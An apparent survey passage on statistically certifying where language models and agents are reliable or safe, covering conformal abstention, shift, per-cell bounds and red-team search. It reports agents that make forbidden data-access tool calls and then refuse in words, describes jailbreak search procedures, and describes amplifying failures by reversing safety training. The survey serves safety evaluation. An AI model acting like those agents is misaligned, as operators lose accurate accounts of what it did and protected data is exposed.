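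Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations, a bound that accounts for the variance of the errors certified 72, and the best method certified 80, or 11%. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data, and 1 of 409 certificates failed over five splits of the data. But 72 of the 80 came from the 88 configurations whose errors varied least in size. Structured records were by far the easiest task to certify, and Kotte acknowledges that their template-based format may have helped. Today's best models make fewer errors than the ones tested, so more configurations would probably pass with them.

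The confidence scores were another obstacle. The models reported an average confidence of 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. A score can be judged by how often it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, which a coin flip would do 50% of the time. Outside the structured records, a score based on the gap between the probabilities of the model's top choices did so only 49% to 62% of the time. A score based on how often the model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question ten times did so 60% to 82% of the time.

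Agreement between repeated answers does not reveal an error when a model makes the same mistake every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. For Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, many right and many wrong answers scored zero because the model gave the same answer every time, so no threshold could separate them. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, scores of this type could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model abstained on almost every question. They improved the results by adding a small classifier, trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. The classifier requires labelled examples, and they tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

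### When the questions change

Calibration data come from the past or from a benchmark, and users may ask different questions. This distribution shift breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee depends on. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 transfers. For example, models calibrated on news articles had to find names in social media posts, and models calibrated on trivia had to answer real Google queries. Fourteen of the 16 transfers exceeded the 10% target, and the other two met it by answering almost nothing.

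These tests were severe, with model error rates between 40% and 84% on the new datasets. The abstention floor implies that the models would have had to decline at least a third of the inputs, and more than 80% in the worst case. An operator could have learned this by measuring the error rate on even a small labelled sample of the new data.

Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each answer depending on whether the answer was right. It missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers too. Kotte blames the high error rates, but the update rule may be another cause. As printed in the paper, the rule lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which makes the system answer more. In half of the transfers, the system ended up answering at least 90% of the inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence against adaptive methods.

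A more cautious monitor, which abstains whenever the evidence so far does not support the target, did not miss the target on any of the 16. Where the target was achievable, it still answered 65% to 97% of inputs. However, it has to be given the right answer to every question, including those it declined. At the clinic, someone would have to check all the questions, which removes much of the point of having a chatbot.

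Milder shifts do less damage. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options, as in routing customer requests. The shifts were new topics, changes in how often each option was correct, requests that fit no option, and altered lists of options. The target was again 10%. A certified threshold on a learned risk score exceeded it in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for a threshold on the model's highest probability and 9 to 14 for answering only when a conformal set contained a single option. The risk score probably did better partly because Saeed and colleagues trained and calibrated it on two other shifts as well as on ordinary data. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen.

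If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, reweighting the calibration messages can restore the guarantee. Suppose the clinic takes over a children's practice, and the share of messages from parents rises from 5% to 50%. Each calibration message from a parent then counts ten times as much as before, and every other calibration message counts about half as much. This works only if the right answer to any given message has not changed.

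The weights are hard to estimate for free text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that prompts vary in too many ways, and that extreme weights lead to sets containing every possible answer. They turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and derive the weights from its output. They also limit the weight given to the new prompt. On exam questions from different subjects, their sets contained the right answer more reliably than standard sets did.

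### Certify or refuse

A system can meet any error target by answering hardly anything. If the clinic's chatbot answers one question in a thousand and gets it right, a certificate that limits only the error rate is valid but of little practical use. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires the system to answer at least a share β of the new traffic, with at most a share α of those answers wrong. The method either certifies both conditions together or issues no certificate.

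The cost depends on how close β is to the largest share that the system could answer while meeting the error target. Write s for the distance between the two. Leaving out constant factors, and assuming that the operator knows exactly how the traffic has shifted, the smallest distance at which certification is possible is

s ≈ (1/κ)√(β/n) + √(β/m).

Here n is the number of labelled cases from the old traffic and m the number of unlabelled cases from the new traffic. κ measures how far the error rate on borderline questions exceeds the target. Labelled cases are needed to bound the errors, while unlabelled ones are enough to count how many questions the system would answer. For β = 60% and κ = 0.2, the two terms imply roughly these amounts of data:

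| Distance from the limit | Labelled cases | Unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1,500 | 60 |
| 5 percentage points | 6,000 | 240 |
| 1 percentage point | 150,000 | 6,000 |

Halving the distance quadruples the amount of data needed. Liu and colleagues found almost exactly this growth in simulations designed to match the theory, and somewhat slower growth in two other sets of simulations.

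In practice, the operator has to estimate the shift, which requires much more data. In one simulated case, certification succeeded every time with 16,384 data points when the shift was known, but needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many, when it was estimated. For certification to succeed at least occasionally, the ratio was 128. Some of this difference comes from other details of the two methods. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 with a known shift and 8 with an estimated one, and none of these certificates was wrong. A naive rule that treated estimates as exact certified all 1,024 settings, but its failure rate was significantly too high in 662 of them.

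Liu and colleagues then tested the method on a real shift in the data. They calibrated it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied the result to NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. They required at least 60% of questions answered and at most 10% of answers wrong. The method gave no certification in any of the 2,000 runs, half of them with Llama 3 8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

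A method that certifies so rarely would probably refuse in many feasible cases too, so the refusals alone do not show that the requirement was impossible to meet. A separate check against the correct answers provides stronger evidence. If 10% errors were allowed, Llama could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even with 20% errors allowed, DeepSeek could have answered only about 53%. More data would not have helped, so the operator would need a better model or a less demanding requirement.

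The naive rule issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs, although about 28% of the answers it approved were wrong. For DeepSeek, it issued only one certificate in 1,000 runs, and that certificate was also wrong.

### What an average can hide

All these guarantees concern an average. Suppose 90% of the clinic's questions come from adults, and the chatbot gets 2% of its answers to them wrong. The other 10% come from parents asking about their children, and it gets 50% of those wrong. The average error rate is

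0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%.

With enough data, the chatbot passes a 10% target even though it gets about half of parents' questions wrong. It could even get all of them wrong and still meet the target, provided it made no other mistakes. Its confidence score may not reveal the problem, because the model may be just as confident about children's doses as about adults'.

Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over all cases, and conditional if it holds for a given kind of case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, so the marginal guarantee is no use to a young patient.

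The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which gives a group-conditional guarantee. The chatbot must then decline at least (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 44%, of parents' questions. Parents send a tenth of the questions, so this adds only about 4 percentage points to the clinic's overall abstention rate. Saeed and colleagues similarly set a separate threshold for each known type of traffic.

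Every group needs its own labelled data. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 correct answers in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If a group sends 1% of the questions, the clinic has to collect about 2,900 questions to get 29 from that group. Someone also has to think of the group in advance, and the system has to recognise its members when they ask.

### Why no guarantee holds at every point

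A guarantee for every individual input would be better, but it is impossible without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, if inputs vary continuously, any method whose guarantee holds at every input must give ranges of infinite average length at almost all of them. The sample almost never contains the exact input in question, so it cannot rule out that the model behaves differently there. A chatbot held to the same standard would have to abstain on nearly everything. The proofs about neural networks in earlier sections avoid this problem because they use the network's weights and a precise formula for safe behaviour, whereas here the right answer has to come from data.

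Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be achievable, one covering every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple method is to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ. Then even if all the errors fall on one group of size δ, that group's error rate is at most α. For an error rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, the doctor would need ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients, which may be too wide to be useful. The researchers prove that no method can do substantially better.

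The difficulty comes from the word "every", which includes groups that nobody would think of, such as an arbitrary selection of dissimilar patients. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups, such as patients of similar age with similar symptoms, but the ranges have to be wider for a richer collection. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several more recent attempts at a workable compromise. In a region report, evaluators should therefore list the groups for which the certificate holds, and readers should treat any other group as unknown.

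### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Like the sampling bounds in earlier sections, these certificates do not protect against someone who searches for inputs the model gets wrong. Checking for distribution shift does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues' method divides traffic into cells and measures changes in each cell's share. In a simulation, they shifted the traffic within cells towards such inputs. Each cell's share stayed the same, so the method detected no shift and issued false certificates.

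Learning from mistakes does not solve the problem either if the operator gets feedback only on the questions the system answered. Kotte proves that under arbitrary shifts, an opponent can force any system that learns this way to break its guarantee, unless it never answers. The operator cannot tell from the answered questions what has changed among the declined ones.

A threshold on confidence also fails to protect against users who want dangerous information, because a model can be both confident and correct about how to make a poison. Evaluators can instead count harmful answers, rather than incorrect ones, as errors and set the threshold on a score that predicts harm. The resulting certificate would give an upper limit on how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, but it would not show how hard it is for a determined user to obtain one.

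## Testing a language model cell by cell

A hospital that wants to know in advance where a chatbot is safe to use needs cells defined by topic, language, tool access or style of request, rather than a confidence threshold. Evaluators send the chatbot a random sample of requests from each cell and bound its failure rate there.

A cell has to be defined by more than its topic. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) defines a "deployment patch" by eight things: the tasks, the formats of input and output, the users, the sources the model consults, the standard for an acceptable answer, the policies in force, the length of the workflow, and the period during which all of this stays the same. If one of these changes enough, different failures become possible, so reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from reviewing contracts from several.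 Evaluators also need a source of requests to sample from, such as past messages or a purpose-written collection, and their bound holds only for requests like the ones in that source.

### How many runs a cell needs

In one run, the evaluators send a request and judge the response. After n runs without a failure, Wilks's bound puts the cell's failure rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

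which is 2.4% for 126 clean runs. To get down to 0.1%, the evaluators need 2,995. If one of the 126 runs fails, the bound rises to 3.7%, by the same binomial formula that Lin and Bansal used for robots.

For the bounds on 100 cells to hold jointly with 95% confidence, evaluators can allow each cell a 0.05% risk of error.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for one cell | Clean runs per cell, 100 cells jointly | Total for 100 cells |
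|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 14,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,598 | 759,800 |

Joint confidence across all cells requires only about 2.5 times as many runs per cell as confidence in each cell separately. The total number of runs depends mostly on the number of cells, which multiplies with every variable the evaluators add.

Published certificates are not always guaranteed to hold jointly. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies defences against attackers who alter harmful prompts. Certifying 50 prompts, with a million samples for each, took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence, but the paper gives no confidence level for all 50 together. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could be as high as 39%.

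With few runs, a cell can remain unknown even after testing. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe response to each of ten prompts, using 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) per prompt. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the probability of a safe response was at most 21% on three of the prompts and at least 54% on the other seven. For one prompt with another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the bounds were 4% and 95%, so that cell remained unknown.

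### Tool-calling agents in six professional domains

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (February 2026) tested six models as agents that could call tools, for example to look up records or read passwords. For each of six professional domains, they wrote seven scenarios in which a user tries to obtain restricted data, some with a jailbreak and some by simply asking. The tools were simulated and returned invented data. The safety property was that the agent attempts no forbidden tool call. A program checked this, so no human or AI judge had to interpret the response.

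These are the percentages of runs in which the agents met the property, with ordinary instructions and about 126 runs per cell:

| Model | Human resources | Legal | Pharmaceuticals | Finance | Education | Software operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 94 | 90 | 80 | 67 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 44 | 16 | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50 | 47 | 22 | 43 | 19 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33 | 43 | 15 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
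| Kimi K2.5 | 57 | 54 | 28 | 21 | 13 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 51 | 41 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

A company that read only Claude's 80% average would not learn that the agent is nearly always safe with personnel files but fails half the time with servers and passwords. The order of difficulty of the domains also differs between models. Software operations was Claude's worst domain, but GPT-5.2 did better there than in pharmaceuticals, finance or education. These results come from the paper's own table and contradict its statement that no model reverses the order. Evaluators therefore cannot identify the difficult domains for one model and assume that they are the same for the next.

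Each rate comes with a 95% confidence interval. Once someone sets a limit on failures, evaluators can use the interval to label the cell. If the limit is 5%, a cell is certified safe when its whole interval lies above 95%, certified unsafe when the whole interval lies below 95%, and unknown otherwise. Claude's interval in human resources runs from 93% to 100%, so that cell is unknown. Its interval in software operations runs from 40% to 58%, so that cell is certified unsafe.

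The results depended on the operator's instructions. GPT-5.2's average rose from 31% to 73% when Cartagena and Teixeira told the agents to check that each action was authorised, and fell to 16% when they told the agents to use tools proactively. Claude's average varied less, between 74% and 95%. With the cautious instructions, Claude had no failures in human resources, pharmaceuticals or finance, and the intervals there run from 97% to 100%. An operator knows which instructions it has given, so instructions are a practical variable for defining cells.

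### What an agent writes and what it does

Most safety tests for language models cover only text. Cartagena and Teixeira also recorded whether the agent's final message refused the request, and counted the cases where it refused in words after making the forbidden call. When instructed to use tools proactively, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had already made a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of them. Claude's share was 7%. Even with the cautious instructions, the researchers found 219 such cases across the six models.

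Some of these agents may have fetched the data and then decided not to pass it on, and the study cannot always distinguish this from a refusal that meant nothing. Either way, the query has already reached the database. Nearly half of the 219 cases came from the legal domain, which had the second-highest average in the table above. A map based on refusals would therefore have misplaced some of the danger. If the model can act, evaluators should make a separate map for actions.

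Inactivity also helps explain the high rates. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with ordinary instructions, and an agent that calls nothing cannot make a forbidden call. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. This second measure is strict, because in four of the six domains any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden. A company that wants to keep its data from leaving can use the overall rate, but one that plans to train the agent to be more active should look at the rate among runs with calls, since the safety that came from inactivity may disappear.

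### Runs that are not independent

The formula for clean runs assumes that each run is drawn independently from the cell. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, 126 runs cover seven scenarios, with three repetitions of each combination of two wordings and three monitoring arrangements. Monitoring did not detectably change what the agents attempted, so the 18 runs of each scenario repeat much the same request.

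Statisticians correct for such clusters with an effective sample size. If every cluster has m runs and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same cluster, then roughly

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If runs of the same scenario are uncorrelated, the 126 runs count as 126 independent runs. If all 18 runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, they count as only seven, and seven runs without a failure give an upper bound of 35% on the failure rate. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 13, and the bound is roughly 20%. Claude's clean record in pharmaceuticals is strong evidence about the seven scenarios tested but weak evidence about new ones. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge the correlation, but their intervals for single cells do not account for it. Most of their comparisons between instructions held when they kept only one repetition of each configuration.

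New scenarios are harder to obtain than new runs. The experiment, with 17,496 planned runs, cost about $120 in fees. At that price, the 759,800 runs in the table of sample sizes would cost about $5,200, a small amount for an AI company. Writing thousands of realistic, distinct requests for each of 100 cells is much more work.

### Combining cells and borrowing between them

An operator who knows how people will use the system can combine the cells into one figure by weighting each cell by its share of use. If 90% of the restricted-data requests to Claude concerned human resources and 10% software operations, the safe rate would be 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 49%, or about 93%. With the shares reversed, it would be about 54%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes such weights, called an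 operational profile, from traditional software engineering. It also converts failure rates into the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tasks.

Their method reduces the amount of testing by using results from one cell to help estimate related cells. Results on Python programming inform the estimate for C++ programming, but not for law. The evaluators start from a range of prior assumptions and report the resulting range of conclusions. Using related results helps when neighbouring cells are alike. But a cell that is much worse than its neighbours will look better than it is until it has enough data of its own, so the method is better suited to making a first estimate than to certifying a dangerous cell.

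### Prompts that look safe in a few runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Benchmarks often send each prompt only one to three times. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, and three clean runs rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

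*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) compared the two approaches on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, using prompts from the categories of AIR-BENCH 2024. With three runs each, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then ran the prompts up to 100 times, and many that had looked safe failed some of the time. This happened even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness.

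Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure rate rose with the number of runs before it levelled off. More runs should not cause this rise. They give each prompt more chances to fail at least once, so fewer prompts keep a clean record, but the estimated failure rate is correct on average even with one run per prompt. The rise must have another cause, such as chance or a difference in how the runs were carried out or judged. The sound conclusion is only that a few clean runs of a prompt do not show that it is safe.

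A longer version of the study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), shows how much depends on the definition of failure. These are the rates for two of the models over 90 prompts, with 100 runs each:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
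| Any of these or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma fails 4, 11 or 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the row. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures are incoherent answers to malicious requests. A hospital may not mind those, so it needs to see the rows separately.

The results also depend on the judge that labels the responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the responses to between 18% and 28% of the prompts switched between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 27% with one AI judge and 32% with another. Larsen found that at least some of the changes at temperature zero came from the judge rather than the model. A bound computed from a judge's labels covers only the failures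 that the judge recognises. If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, a bound of 0.1% on the recognised failures corresponds to a bound of 0.125% on all failures.

### Measuring very rare failures

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) observes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure, "but zero is not a rate". Such a result does put an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. But with a million daily users, a model that fails for 1,500 of them and one that fails for three could both pass the test. To distinguish them, the paper's method makes failures more common by reversing the effect of the model's safety training, then calculates the original failure rate from the failures that appear.

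Another way to reduce the number of runs is to sample more heavily where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems whose names and numbers a program can vary, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The errors clustered around particular values. In one problem, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A program learned which values tend to cause errors and drew them more often. The researchers then corrected for the extra draws, so that if a value appeared ten times as often as it would in ordinary sampling, each failure on it counted as one tenth. In the best case, this reduced the number of runs by a factor of 156.

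A cell with an average failure rate of 0.1% may consist of a large part with almost no failures and a small part with many. Evaluators who find the small part can make it a separate cell. This is easier for arithmetic than for conversation, because Kim and colleagues could list every value in advance, but nobody has a list of all the ways to ask for dangerous help.

Evaluators can sometimes prove that a model is unsafe on a single prompt without waiting for a failure to occur by chance. A model writes by giving each possible next word (or part of a word) a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the words in it. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer the model towards harmful answers, calculate each answer's probability without steering, and add up these probabilities.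 If they find 1,000 different harmful answers with a probability of one in a billion each, the probability of harm is at least one in a million. This result needs no statistical confidence level, but it does depend on judging correctly which answers are harmful. Evaluators also need access to the model's probabilities. The proof covers one prompt, so it certifies that the cell is unsafe for at least that prompt.

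### Searching for the worst behaviour in each cell

Random sampling shows what ordinary requests lead to. To learn what an attacker could achieve, evaluators have to search. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, first published in February, divided prompts into a grid of 25 by 25 cells. One axis measures how indirect a request is, from plain to metaphorical. The other measures how much authority the user claims. A language model assigns each prompt its position. The search then works as follows:

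1. Place 100 starting prompts in their cells, and score the response to each from 0 to 1. The score is the highest rating that AI judges give it across ten kinds of harm.
2. Choose a prompt from a filled cell and alter it, for example by rephrasing it or making it more indirect.
3. Find the new prompt's cell and score the response.
4. Keep the new prompt if the cell is empty or if its score is higher than that of the prompt already there.
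5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of 15,000 queries runs out.

The resulting maps for three models had very different shapes:

| Model | Cells filled | Filled cells with a score above 0.5 | Average score | Shape of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 370 of 394 | 0.93 | A high plateau with a few narrow gaps |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 146 of 227 | 0.73 | Separate clusters of high scores |
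| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0 of 452 | 0.47 | Flat, with no score above 0.50 |

(The paper's summary reports that the search filled at most 63% of the grid, but its results table gives 72% for GPT-5-Mini.) A developer could use such maps to decide what kind of repair to try. Extra training on particular styles of request might help with GPT-OSS-20B's clusters, but Llama-3-8B's weakness has little to do with style.

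Each score reflects the worst response found in a cell, not how often the model fails there. A cell scores 1 if a single prompt in it produces a very harmful response, whether every other prompt would do the same or only one in 10,000. The score can only rise as the search continues, so it also depends on the number of queries, which averaged 24 per cell. Because the search does not draw prompts at random, no formula can turn a low score into a bound on the failure rate. In the terms of a region report, a high score certifies that a cell is unsafe at at least one point, provided the judges are right. A low score leaves the cell unknown, although Munshi and colleagues colour such cells green and call them safe.

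The safety of empty cells is also unknown. The researchers describe one part of GPT-OSS-20B's grid as "largely unexplored or safe", but those two descriptions mean very different things to a buyer. An established attack method called PAIR filled 63% of the same grid with the same budget, so many of the gaps come from the search rather than the model. However, PAIR found only half as many cells with scores above 0.5, so filling more of the grid doesn't necessarily reveal more of the danger. Repeating a search can also change the results. In smaller tests with 3,000 queries, three searches on Llama 4 Maverick filled 24% of the grid on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

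The share of the map coloured red depends on the cut-off. GPT-5-Mini has no unsafe cells because the researchers count only scores above 0.5, and its highest score is exactly 0.50. Since its average is 0.47, more than 70% of its filled cells would count as unsafe at a cut-off of 0.4, even though the model would be the same. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the cut-off before the search, explaining what a response at that score looks like, and publishing the scores along with the colours.

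### Boundaries drawn after seeing the data

Random variation alone can produce a convincing map of safe and dangerous areas. Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests in each of 100 cells, and evaluators test every cell 50 times. The chance that a cell shows no failures is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so about 36 cells look clean. About eight others show three or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 6%. Someone will probably find an explanation for this pattern, even though every cell has the same underlying failure rate.

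The error becomes serious when the evaluators combine the clean cells into one region. They now have 1,800 runs without a failure, so the formula gives a bound of 0.17%. The true rate is 2%, about 12 times as high. The bound fails because the evaluators chose these cells for their clean record. RF-ProVe guards against this mistake by using fresh samples. If the evaluators tested the same 36 cells another 50 times each, they should expect about 36 failures.

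Small categories have the same problem even when nobody is selecting on purpose. Larsen's prompts had no usable category labels, so he sorted them afterwards into 12 kinds of harm by keyword. Requests about copyright were the least stable, with 89% of 112 prompts changing category often. Requests about self-harm looked perfectly stable, but there were only 15. If they were a random sample, up to 18% of such prompts could still be unstable, or 31% after allowing for the 12 categories. Larsen presents his analysis of what makes prompts unstable as exploratory.

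The simplest remedy is to fix the cells before testing and bound their failure rates jointly. In the example, 50 clean runs then support a weak but valid bound of 14% per cell. Evaluators can also draw any boundary that follows the cells' edges after testing, because if no cell fails more than 14% of the time, no combination of cells does.

Evaluators can use one set of runs to find the boundaries and a separate set to certify the result. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) follows this pattern for AI safety filters. It develops candidate instructions for the filter on training data, computes exact bounds for them on separate data, and divides the permitted risk of error among all the candidates. For the region of 36 clean cells, 299 fresh runs without a failure would support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A region that fails 2% of the time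 would pass that test about once in 400 attempts.

Evaluators can use each set of fresh data for only one retest. If the region fails and they redraw the boundary to leave out the new failures, they have again used the results to choose the region, so they need a third set of runs to test it.

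## Using task difficulty to predict where a model is reliable

Testing a model cell by cell takes many runs because each cell needs its own. Evaluators could avoid most of this work if they could rank tasks by difficulty and knew that the model's failure rate never falls as tasks get harder. If the model passed 299 random tasks at one level of difficulty, its failure rate there would be at most 1%, with 95% confidence, and the same limit would hold at every easier level. A hospital could also rate a request's difficulty before sending it to the model, whereas most confidence scores come only with the answer.

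Predicting where a model is reliable from task difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that ranks tasks in the same order as the model's failure rates. Failures must also become rare on the easiest tasks.

### Looking for a region of easy tasks

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a region in 32 models. They tested ten of OpenAI's GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. Some were raw models, and developers had trained the others further to follow instructions. The models did five kinds of task:

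| Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Unscrambling words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
| Reformatting or editing information, such as a conference schedule | Length of the texts and how much they differ |

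The researchers surveyed people, mostly non-experts, to find the measures that best matched human expectations. They converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92. They asked every question in 15 wordings and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

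Errors became more common as difficulty rose in almost every case, so people's expectations predicted where the models would struggle. But the models still made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the answers right even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

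There was no safe region at the hard end either, where declining to answer could have prevented errors. Models with further training avoided fewer questions than raw models and gave more wrong answers instead. They also did not avoid questions more often as difficulty rose.

### What has changed since 2024

The study left out models that reason at length before answering or use tools, as today's leading models do. A model that can run a program doesn't have to add 50-digit numbers by itself, so the study's error rates are out of date. That doesn't settle whether models now complete easy tasks without errors.

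Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar mistakes by slightly newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but these examples don't show how often the models fail. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They took 15 older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving at 90% to 95%, and removed or corrected faulty questions. On most of these benchmarks, faulty questions had caused more than half of the apparent failures.

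Real failures remained, however. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no leading model of January 2025 scored 100%. Most of these models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They answered that "it" refers to the pen rather than the coffee.

Vendrow and colleagues define a model's reliability frontier as the hardest benchmark on which it makes no mistakes. Evaluators want this kind of boundary, but the cleaned benchmarks have only 100 to 274 questions each. Even a perfect score on the largest one is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.1%, at 95% confidence.

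A change of wording can also turn success into failure without making the task noticeably harder. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 simple requests, such as "write a blog post of at least 400 words", and made ten close variants of each. GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9% of the original requests. When it had to succeed on all ten variants, its score was 18.3% lower, at about 78%. If it had failed independently on each variant, with the same 95.9% success rate, the score would have been 66%, so the failures clustered on certain requests. That clustering is encouraging for anyone trying to map the failures, but a difficulty rating would hardly distinguish one variant from another.

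### Eighteen scales instead of one

A long addition and a graduate chemistry question are hard for different reasons. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. The amount of material matters because a question with ten simple additions takes no more mathematical skill than a question with one, but gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

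Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. For example, one well-known psychological test asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved in her absence. It may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The method works as follows:

1. A language model applies written rubrics for the 18 scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gives 289,944 ratings.
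2. The model under evaluation answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the evaluators plot its success rate against the level of demand and read off an ability score. The 18 scores form the model's ability profile.
4. They train a second program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer correctly. The assessor also takes into account how easy the answer is to guess.

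The researchers applied this to 15 language models. Their assessors predicted success on individual questions better than two common alternatives, a fine-tuned language model and a predictor based on numerical representations of the text. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that the assessors had not seen in training. This matters for a region report because users will bring tasks that no benchmark contains.

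*Scales++*, by a different team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), used 16 of the scales to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small sample of its questions. With 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the predictions were off by 2.9 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to compare models, but not to show that a failure rate is below 1%. Rating a question took 16 calls to GPT-4o, so the team also trained a small network that estimates all the ratings in one step. An operator who wants to rate every incoming request would need a method that uses similarly little compute.

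### From an ability profile to a region

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate their idea with a model whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure, because the task's second demand is above the model's ability. The same numbers can also produce a region. Suppose that the scales are the ones in this table:

| Scale | Ability | Demand of the task | Highest demand within the ability | Highest demand with two levels to spare |
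|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Specialist knowledge | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

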